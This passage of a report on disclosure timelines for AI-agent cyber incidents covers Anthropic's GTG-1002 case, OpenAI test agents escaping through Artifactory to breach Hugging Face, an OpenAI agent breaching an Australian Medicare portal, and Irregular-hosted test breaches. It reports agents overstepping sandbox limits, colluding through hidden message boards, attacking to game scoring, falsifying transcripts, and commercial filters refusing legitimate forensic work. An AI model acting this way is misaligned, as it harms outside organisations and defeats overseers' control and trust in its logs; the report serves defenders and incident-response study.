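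The delay matters more because banning the accounts didn't end the danger. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer-term use, and the agent had created a hidden account in at least one victim's database. Those teams wouldn't need Claude to get back in. Any victim that Anthropic failed to identify could still have had intruders in its systems in November, with no reason to look for them.

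### The content of Anthropic's report

Anthropic gives a detailed account of the operation, from the choice of targets to the files in which the agent recorded its progress. It describes how the agent tested stolen passwords across internal databases, software repositories and logging systems. It lists the types of tools involved, such as network scanners and password crackers, most of which were standard and freely available. It doesn't give the addresses the attackers used, any domain names or file hashes, or the version of Claude.

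Some of this was probably available. To check whether an attack had worked, the agent had the target's system connect to a server, and such an attack normally has to contain the server's address. At least some of those addresses presumably passed through Anthropic's systems. They might have been out of use by November, but organisations could still have searched their September logs for them.

The claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work has a little more behind it than Mittelsteadt and colleagues allow. Anthropic bases it on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and puts human effort at 10 to 20 percent. It doesn't explain how it combined these. It also gives two worked examples, with times:

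- To find and exploit a weakness, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.
- To extract a database, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

Human work takes up between about 1 and 14 percent of the time in these examples. Anthropic must therefore have counted something other than time, or included human work from other parts of the campaign. In the full report, the figure refers to "tactical operations", but the public announcement applies it to the whole campaign, which would include building the attack software. People built that software, and outsiders don't know how long it took them.

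The announcement also contained a plainer mistake. Anthropic first wrote that the agent had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The original rate was roughly a thousand times too high, and a defender who set an alarm at that rate would never have caught the attack. Anthropic marked the correction on the page, but an automated feed would have needed a way to send it to everyone who had already used the first figure.

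Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attribution. A potential victim could use the claim to judge whether it was a likely target, but could not check the claim without the evidence.

### The critics and Anthropic's reasons

Three days after the report came out, the security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that it had no hard technical data others could use to investigate: "No IOCs. No code snippets. No network captures." The post also called the report a blueprint that a capable hacker could follow, and asked why Chinese spies who wanted to stay hidden would use an American company's model when they had plenty of Chinese ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues reached a similar view of the report's practical value six months later.

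The complaint about missing data is correct. The question about Chinese models is reasonable, but it raises doubt about the motive and isn't evidence against the attribution. The claim that the report gave attackers a blueprint seems overstated, since Anthropic describes the design of the attack software in general terms and doesn't publish the prompts or the code. Still, attackers probably got an idea of what was possible from the report, and defenders got little they could use against this particular group.

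Anthropic's stated reasons for publishing suggest that it meant to encourage long-term investment rather than to warn of a live threat. It wanted to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences against the misuse of AI, and it expected other attackers to adopt the same techniques. It advised security teams to experiment with AI for tasks such as detecting threats and assessing weaknesses. A thirteen-page account of a new kind of attack serves that purpose fairly well, but as a warning it was late and hard to act on. Anthropic could have met both needs by publishing a page of addresses and dates in September and the full account in November.

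Anthropic added some detail in June 2026, when *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of numbered attack techniques. The paper attributes 30 techniques to GTG-1002 and names three of them, including remote login and the bundling of stolen data. It also reveals that the attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with tools for security testing. The paper came out almost nine months after detection and still included no addresses, domains or hashes.

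Their analysis also shows a problem with an alert standard that puts techniques first. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, yet its list of techniques resembled those of dozens of medium-risk attackers. It differed from them in the software that let the agent link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next, which has no technique number in ATT&CK. An alert could therefore list every technique correctly, and readers would still not learn that they were facing an agent.

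Guru and colleagues write that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The infrastructure may be the chemical manufacturers on Anthropic's November list of targets. But that list mentioned no utilities, so a water or power utility manager who read it could easily have concluded that the campaign had nothing to do with them.

They add that Anthropic continually shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry, but don't specify whether these included indicators from GTG-1002. If so, Anthropic had the data that mbgsec wanted and shared it only with chosen recipients.

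### The next morning at a hospital or utility

Suppose that a hospital with a small IT team, which neither attacker had targeted, read each alert on the day it appeared.

On 18 July, the team could search its email records for the attachment and its computers for the folder and file names. It could block ".pif" email attachments, which hospital staff are unlikely to need, and check whether office computers had been contacting Hugging Face. If it had suitable security software, it could load another company's detection rules once they were available. All of this would take about a morning. The search would most likely have found nothing, because the known emails went to Ukrainian government bodies, but the team would have had some reason to think that this version of the malware had not reached the hospital.

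The team would also have needed a translation tool, a news report or someone who could read Ukrainian. From 28 July, a hospital that waited for the official English version could have searched for the attachment but not the folder.

On 14 November, the same team would have had nothing specific to search for or block. It could have looked for unfamiliar administrator accounts, or for one account trying many internal systems in quick succession. These checks are sensible, but they would also turn up legitimate activity, which a team without a security analyst would struggle to distinguish from an attack. The team could also have reviewed who had access to its databases. Security guides recommended these precautions long before AI agents existed.

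The team also could not find out whether it was one of the roughly thirty targets. If it received no notice, it could rule itself out only by assuming that Anthropic had identified every victim and would have told it. Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" but did not explain when it considered a notice inappropriate.

The issuers' positions explain part of this contrast. CERT-UA had a copy of the malware, and publishing warnings is its job. Anthropic had records of its customers' activity, which are harder to turn into a list of traces without exposing victims. But this affects what Anthropic could publish more than when.

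### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's next collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives defenders noticeably more to use. It covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report names malware, and several of its cases include tables of indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, domains they controlled and identifiers of their Telegram groups. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, it also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. Anthropic thus supplied two of the three things that mbgsec had found lacking in November.

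The attributions are also better supported, and readers can at least see what kind of evidence Anthropic relied on. Anthropic places one group of Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha and describes two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. It links a Russian espionage campaign to a known group by comparing its findings with public reporting.

For the cyber cases, Anthropic names only the model families involved (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), not the versions. But in the same report, when it accuses Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities, it specifies Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, so it can evidently identify versions when it considers them important.

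Public alerts have not become faster. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) dates the report to 10 September. If Anthropic stopped an operation in December and published nothing about it before that report, the public waited eight or nine months, far longer than for GTG-1002. Microsoft reported on one method from the Russian campaign earlier, in July. The attackers had broken into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to servers carrying malware.

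The Russian case also shows why old indicators become less useful. The attackers' agents checked whether security products recognised their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Some of the malware froze security updates on the victim's computer, so a new detection rule would never have reached that computer.

A systematic list of techniques like the one in OpenAI's report, plus tables of addresses like those Anthropic now publishes, would come close to the content Mittelsteadt and colleagues want, but neither company's schedule would satisfy them.

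For the fastest attacks, even a weekly schedule would be too slow. In one case in the September report, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using nearly the same method each time. A notice issued seven days after the first attack, as fast as CERT-UA's, would have come out after the campaign ended. Companies facing such attacks depend more on precautions taken beforehand. Anthropic advises them to guard the keys to their AI services as carefully as the passwords to their main systems, because the attacker was looking for those keys and used them to attack others.

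## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A year later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the hosting service LAMEHUG had used to reach its language model. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July 2026, about three days after the attack ended. OpenAI was running the agents, but nobody, including OpenAI, knew this when the notice was published.

On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the source of the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. More details followed until 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research organisations published long reports. The public learned about the attack gradually over six weeks, from both Hugging Face and OpenAI.

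### The intrusion in outline

OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access. They could only install software through Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog that fetches and stores software packages.

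No person directed the attack. The agents found flaws in Artifactory and used the software to reach the internet. They collected access tokens that other people had accidentally published and took over an exposed program hosted at Modal, a cloud computing company. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face by uploading datasets that its servers mishandled. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they went from having access to one server to having administrator rights in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

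### The dates at each company

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity began | 11 July, on its own servers | 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through Artifactory |
| Someone detected it | Probably 13 July | In part on 27 June and 5 July; again on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July |
| First victim received notice | Not given | 20 July (Hugging Face) |
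| First partner received notice | Not given; law enforcement by 16 July | 6 July (JFrog, about a flaw in Artifactory) |
| First public notice | 16 July | 21 July |
| Time from detection to public notice | About 3 days | 2 days from the alert of 19 July; 24 days from the alert of 27 June |

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' last recorded action was on Monday 13 July, so the company probably detected them on that day or just before.

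The length of OpenAI's delay depends on which alert one counts from. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and told JFrog about the flaw the next day. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

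OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The signals came 14 and 6 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A public alert on 27 June would have been hard to write because responders had seen only internal activity. Stopping the tests would have done more to protect Hugging Face than any alert, and OpenAI could have done that without telling anyone.

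Sources differ on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report gives 17 July and is the better authority. The programmer Simon Willison lists the contact under 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), a chronology he built from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August.

### The notice of 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a malicious dataset had exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing. The intruder had then stolen credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. Hugging Face attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous agent system. By the time it published the disclosure, the company had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing its credentials.

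Hugging Face advised users to review recent activity on their accounts and to rotate their access tokens, which means replacing them so that the old ones stop working. This was good advice whoever the attacker was, and it suited this attack better than Hugging Face may have known. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents had found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset, all of which allowed changes to the users' files. Rotating those tokens would have stopped the agents from using them.

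The advice to review recent activity was harder to follow because the notice gave no start date. Someone who checked only the weekend of 11 July would have missed the agents' tests of the 14 tokens on 10 July. In May, agents in a separate OpenAI training run had also used six leaked Hugging Face tokens and set up a relay on the site. OpenAI has found no connection between that activity and the July intrusion, but the owners of those six tokens needed to look back almost two months.

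Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Both guesses were wrong, because the model's developer had relaxed the restrictions for a test. The mistake did readers little harm, since they would have replaced their tokens either way.

Later findings added to two other parts of the notice. Hugging Face had not finished assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data, and it later turned out that the intruder had, to a small extent. The company also reported that its software supply chain, meaning its container images and published packages, was clean. That was accurate as far as anyone knows. But according to OpenAI's report, the agents changed a private source code repository on 13 July and set off its automated checks. None of their changes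 reached a release, but they got closer to the supply chain than a reader of the notice would have guessed.

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) was less cautious than Hugging Face itself. It reported that the company had yet to find evidence of access to customer data, which is more reassuring than saying its assessment was unfinished. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* kept this distinction and noted that the company had not publicly attributed the attack.

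The notice appeared on the company's blog. One reader asked in the comments whether there was a feed for notices of future security incidents, but nobody answered in the thread.

### Commercial models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events before it could write much of this. It first tried using leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

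The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. It says using the model let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers or say how much time it lost, but the delay can't have been very long if the notice came out within about three days. A company with less expertise might have lost much more time and published its warning later.

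Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. That is realistic for a company with plenty of computing hardware and AI engineers. Commenters on the notice wondered what smaller firms could run, and disagreed about the hardware required. Open-source models may also become harder to obtain, since Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration was considering a ban on them.

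As a remedy, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. The programme helps defenders who apply before an attack, but Hugging Face joined afterwards, once OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment. Nothing about the activity suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

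On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident. It added that the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation.

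Hugging Face therefore had a trace that pointed to the source. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname, but Hugging Face had already extracted indicators of compromise from its logs by 16 July. If the hostname was among them and Hugging Face had published it, OpenAI might have recognised its own server up to four days earlier. The delay mattered for OpenAI because the agents took control of a cluster in its research environment on 19 July.

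On 16 July the hostname could easily have looked like that of another victim's server, and publishing it would have embarrassed a company that might have done nothing wrong. A private message to the server's owner would have avoided this and worked just as well.

### OpenAI's first statement and its updates

On 21 July, OpenAI published a statement identifying the intruder, the main fact that Hugging Face had lacked. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI said that for the test it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that they had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy. It called these findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand what had happened.

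The statement gave Hugging Face users less reason to worry about a criminal gang, but little they could act on. It was most useful to other AI developers, who could check whether their own test environments had a similar way out. But OpenAI did not name the proxy software, so companies that ran Artifactory did not know that the statement concerned them.

The statement also left out OpenAI's earlier alerts. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. Readers could not have known that responders had linked an ExploitGym run to suspicious behaviour more than three weeks earlier, or that the two investigations were connected only through Hugging Face's reply on 20 July.

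OpenAI added dated updates to the same page. On 28 July it named Artifactory and corrected the impression that the unreleased model was on its way to customers, describing it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. By then JFrog had a fixed version ready, and from that day anyone who ran Artifactory could install it. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that the release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

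OpenAI described the attack first and withheld the name of the flawed product for a week while its maker prepared a fix. This follows the usual practice for software flaws and seems reasonable here. However, the secret may have been easier to discover than usual, because the agents had stored material for attacking Artifactory in a publicly accessible account, and OpenAI began removing it only after the alert of 19 July.

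### The two first notices and the proposed standard

Neither company was trying to follow the alert standard that Mittelsteadt and colleagues had proposed in May, but comparing the notices with the standard's main fields shows what each company could and could not provide at the start.

| Field | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Affected platforms | Present | Partial: Hugging Face named, Artifactory not |
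| Impact | Partial: customer data still under assessment | Partial: other services not mentioned |
| Mitigation options | Present: replace tokens, review accounts | Absent: only general advice on using AI for defence |
| Dates of the activity | Partial: "over a weekend" | Absent |
| Exact model and checkpoint | Absent: not known | Partial: one model named, one not |
| How the model got past its safeguards | Absent: two guesses | Present: OpenAI had relaxed them for a test |
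| Orchestration framework | Partial: resembled a security research tool | Absent |
| Whether other agents were hijacked | Absent | Absent |
| Whether several agents worked together | Partial: a "swarm" of sandboxes | Absent |
| Degree of automation | Present: autonomous from end to end | Present: the models acted on their own |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Partial: main stages in prose | Partial: main stages in prose |
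| Tools the agents used | Partial: unnamed public services | Absent |
| Indicators of compromise | Absent: extracted but withheld | Absent |
| Machine-readable version | Absent | Absent |
| Direct notice to those affected | Partial: promised where required | Partial: Hugging Face and the software maker told |

A few of these marks are debatable. Hugging Face's account of the techniques can be marked as present if a systematic list isn't required. OpenAI mentioned several models but did not indicate that they had cooperated, and their cooperation turned out to be the most unusual feature of the attack.

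Hugging Face left some fields blank because it didn't have the information. OpenAI had less excuse for leaving out the dates, since its own logs contained them. It may not have finished reading the logs, but it could have given a provisional date range.

### Indicators and the other affected services

On 27 July, eleven days after its first notice, Hugging Face published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced its summary in a blog post, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to the summary, the company had reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The first of these took place on the exposed program at Modal, before the agents got into Hugging Face itself.

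This account established that the agents had read some technical records of search queries and five customer datasets, which appeared to contain material related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. Owners of other datasets therefore knew that theirs had not been read. The account also gave examples of the commands the agents had run, which security teams could use to write detection rules. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying it went into such detail "because the technique matters more than the incident."

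Help Net Security noted on 20 July that Hugging Face had not shared the indicators publicly, and the company continued to withhold them. Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, carries a note that credentials, hostnames and indicators are "redacted or genericized". OpenAI's August report mentions a few specific traces, such as the names of two accounts that the agents created on its own server, but these are no use to anyone else. Neither company appears to have published indicators in a machine-readable format.

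The lack of addresses and account names probably mattered little for blocking. The agents sent their instructions and stolen data through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face itself, and few companies would want to block those. It mattered more for a company that wanted to search its old logs to see whether the same agents had visited it in early July.

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. They had relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read data in the remaining two. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly. It did not name the services, say when their owners had been notified, or say whether anyone had told the account holders.

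The August report names Modal, where the agents broke into a customer's program. Modal has confirmed that its platform remained secure. The report calls the service that hosted the storage account "Organization 1". OpenAI found no sign of harm to that organisation beyond the misuse of one account, so withholding its name was probably fair to it. But without the name, its other customers can't decide for themselves whether to check their accounts.

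### How defenders used the notices

National bodies and security organisations began passing on the warning within days. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) summarised Hugging Face's notice for readers in Thailand on 21 July, the day OpenAI identified the models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew on both companies' first notices to advise defenders to isolate any system that runs untrusted code, to use credentials that expire quickly, and not to assume that their investigation tools would accept real attack material. It described these lessons as older than the news, and most of them do predate AI agents.

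Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) came out on 27 July. It gives security managers a checklist of actions for the coming week, month and quarter, and hundreds of them reviewed it. The checklist helps in a different way from a list of addresses, and it could hardly have come out so soon if Hugging Face had waited until August to disclose the intrusion.

Elastic has made the most detailed public use of the notices. It sells security software, so it has an interest in showing that its products would have caught the attack. It matched each stage of Hugging Face's timeline to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Some rules raise an alarm when a server that processes data suddenly starts a command line or a download. Others look for a program collecting passwords, or for stolen credentials being used from an unfamiliar place.

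Elastic prefers such outcomes to specific commands or addresses, which an agent can easily change. It also lists habits that distinguished these agents from a human intruder: they repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed skilful steps with malformed commands. Elastic treats these habits only as supporting evidence and does not recommend blocking anything because of them.

Most of the rules already existed, so the notices told customers which ones to prioritise. Elastic also assigned standard technique numbers from the ATT&CK catalogue to the attack, a job the alert standard would give to the issuer. Gaps in the notices limited Elastic's work. For instance, neither company had published a full list of the programs that processed the data, so Elastic could only give examples of programs to watch. It demonstrated its product on a replay built from public information and invented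 data, which is weaker evidence than a test on the real logs. Elastic does not claim complete coverage.

Elastic's summary also slightly distorts what Hugging Face wrote. Hugging Face said that the names and files of the five datasets suggested a connection with the benchmarks, but Elastic said that the datasets contained benchmark solutions. A vendor's customers may never read the original, so they would take this as established.

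### The reports of 26 August

Fortune (2026) reported that by late July, security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's first notice and 37 days after OpenAI had identified the agents as its own.

On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The study found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

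The study also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal test solutions, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had both said. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up their message board, but they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented that check. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

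The difference could affect who thinks they are at risk. Agents that only search for answers would probably target sites that store them, while agents that try to learn how a test works might target anyone who built or hosts any part of it.

Both reports also discuss whether an agent's records can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. It isn't obvious how both statements can be true, which matters to any issuer that bases an alert on an agent's own logs. Hugging Face compared the agents' logs with those of its own systems, which seems safer.

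The independent study describes its own limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and read the transcripts largely with the help of AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text except the scope and terms of the work, though they state that the report notes any important removal.

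How OpenAI conducted its own investigation was outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in its report. Therefore, nobody outside the company has publicly examined the decision to let the tests continue after 27 June, which is probably the most important decision in the episode for anyone interested in warnings.

### What waiting would have gained

Hugging Face could have published a more complete notice by waiting, but its advice to replace tokens would have been the same. It would have known which models were involved after five more days and had a firm answer on customer data after eleven. If it had waited to learn the motive and the number of agents, it would have published after 41 days, still sooner than the two months or so Anthropic took to publish on GTG-1002.

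It is harder to show that the early notice prevented any harm. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by then, and OpenAI's report describes no break-in at another organisation after 13 July. The notice did give users a reason to replace tokens that the agents had collected. It also meant that when OpenAI asked about stolen credentials on 20 July, both companies already knew of an incident that might explain them.

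The notice may also have made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. OpenAI had strong legal reasons to say little, and Schneier publicly asked why nobody was charging it under the main US law against computer hacking. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and had found OpenAI's server in its own evidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing one day after making the connection, but concealment would have been very difficult by then.

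The late reports were also useful. Wijk and colleagues went back to OpenAI twice for more data, partly because they had pointed out gaps in what they had seen. To design safer tests, AI developers need the team's findings about how the agents cooperated, but a user deciding on 16 July whether to replace a token did not need them.

Publishing in stages works only if readers of the first notice hear about the corrections. OpenAI put its updates at the top of its original statement, where later readers would see them. Hugging Face published its findings in a new post, and its 16 July notice still describes the model as unknown. Neither company offered a way for people who had already acted on the first version to receive corrections. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety will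 be solved "in the open". His company was very open by the standards of 2025, but it would have been more open if it had also provided a list of indicators and a subscription feed.

Hugging Face could warn people before OpenAI did only because it noticed the intrusion. If it had not, the first warning would probably have been a private message from OpenAI on 20 July, nine days after the agents got in. Many organisations could not have detected these agents over a weekend, so they depend on the developer to stop the agents or tell them about the intrusion.

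OpenAI has since set itself faster internal deadlines. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour by a model, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. The plan sets no deadline for telling anyone outside the company. OpenAI says only that it will clarify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", a phrase close to the one Anthropic used in 2025.

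## Agent breakouts disclosed weeks or months later

Unlike Hugging Face, several organisations did not notice when AI developers' agents entered their systems in 2026. The public often learned of these cases from a journalist or an outside researcher.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, the agent turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, based on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages,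 which the government released on 23 November.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had used the public reporting page to make the server carry out instructions. The model needed no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

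OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity begun after the Hugging Face intrusion. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They started validating the report on Monday 14 September, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day. They rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

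Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he complains that OpenAI gave no notice before 10 September, and adds that investigators will examine why government systems missed the breach. Other organisations could do little with the announcement, because they were told that an agent had worked around a refusal but not how. The flaw may have been specific to this portal, since Services Australia set up a team to fix the service's own code.

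### Where the 97 days went

The public heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 more before emailing the agency. The prime minister announced the breach 14 days after that email.

The evidence was presumably in OpenAI's records from the first day, but nobody looked for it until after the Hugging Face intrusion. Services Australia didn't detect the breach either. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

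By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review covers tests back to November 2025. Telling the agency in August would have taken OpenAI one email.

The Australian government was responsible for most of the final 14 days of delay. It had a good reason to keep quiet until the portal went offline on 15 September, because an announcement could have helped others exploit the open flaw. It then waited another nine days. On 18 September, a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would report the breach publicly. The agency's head of information security replied that he would contact OpenAI, and later wrote that he would seek its agreement that neither side would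 publish anything without the other's consent.

A notification deadline that starts at detection would apply to the 43 days after 12 August but not to the 54 days before it. It could also discourage developers from searching their logs, since they can't be late in reporting a breach they haven't found. The deadline therefore needs to be paired with a rule on how often developers must check what their agents have done.

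### The dates at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins that date back to April. In each test, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online.

One model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

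Anthropic started searching its transcripts on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic published its account six days after detection, which is fast, but the account is incomplete as a warning because it does not name the malicious package. Anthropic gave the indicators to PyPI's staff. It counted one security company among the affected organisations because the model had used that company's stolen credentials to go further. Any other owners of the 15 systems could not tell from the post whether they had run the package.

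Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's systems during a test. The Information, a technology news site, had first reported the story earlier that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta learned of the breach from a contractor and promised a full retrospective "once we have all the facts."

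In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test. It guessed a password in one case and used login details it had found in public repositories in the other two. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google learned of the breaches in late July and confirmed them only after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* dates the confirmation to Friday 18 September.

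The table also includes an attack on RubyGems, a software registry, which outside researchers traced to OpenAI.

| Event | OpenAI: Medicare portal | Anthropic: three organisations | Meta: one company | Google: three companies | OpenAI: RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity began | 19 June | April (earliest case) | Not given | May | 11 May |
| Developer detected it | By 12 August | 23–24 July | Probably late July, from its contractor | Late July, from its contractor | Not given |
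| First victim received notice | 10 September | 27 July | Not given | Not given; by 18 September | None before September, according to the researchers |
| First partner received notice | Not given | 27 July (the contractor) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| First public notice | 24 September | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September | 12 May without the source; 11 September with it |
| Delay in detecting | Up to 54 days | About 3 to 4 months | Not known | About 2 to 3 months | Not known |
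| Delay in telling the victim | At least 29 days | 3 days | Not known | At most about 7 weeks | Not known |
| Delay in telling the public | At least 43 days | 6 days | About a week | About 7 weeks | Not known |

In every case where both intervals are known, the developer took longer to notice the activity than it then took for the public to hear about it. Anthropic's dates may still change this pattern, because it had more incidents to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* mentions a fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed in September.

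### One contractor, several causes

The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all happened in test environments from Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses AI models for security risks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some of the company's environments had unintended internet access. The company called Meta's case the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas Anthropic attributed the problem to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said that both could have checked the logs more thoroughly.

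In both the Google and Anthropic cases, a fictional target also had the same name as a real company. The developers may have used the same test scenario, and their models may have attacked the same company, but nobody has confirmed either. If someone had spotted the open connection in April, Irregular could have closed it before Google's test in May.

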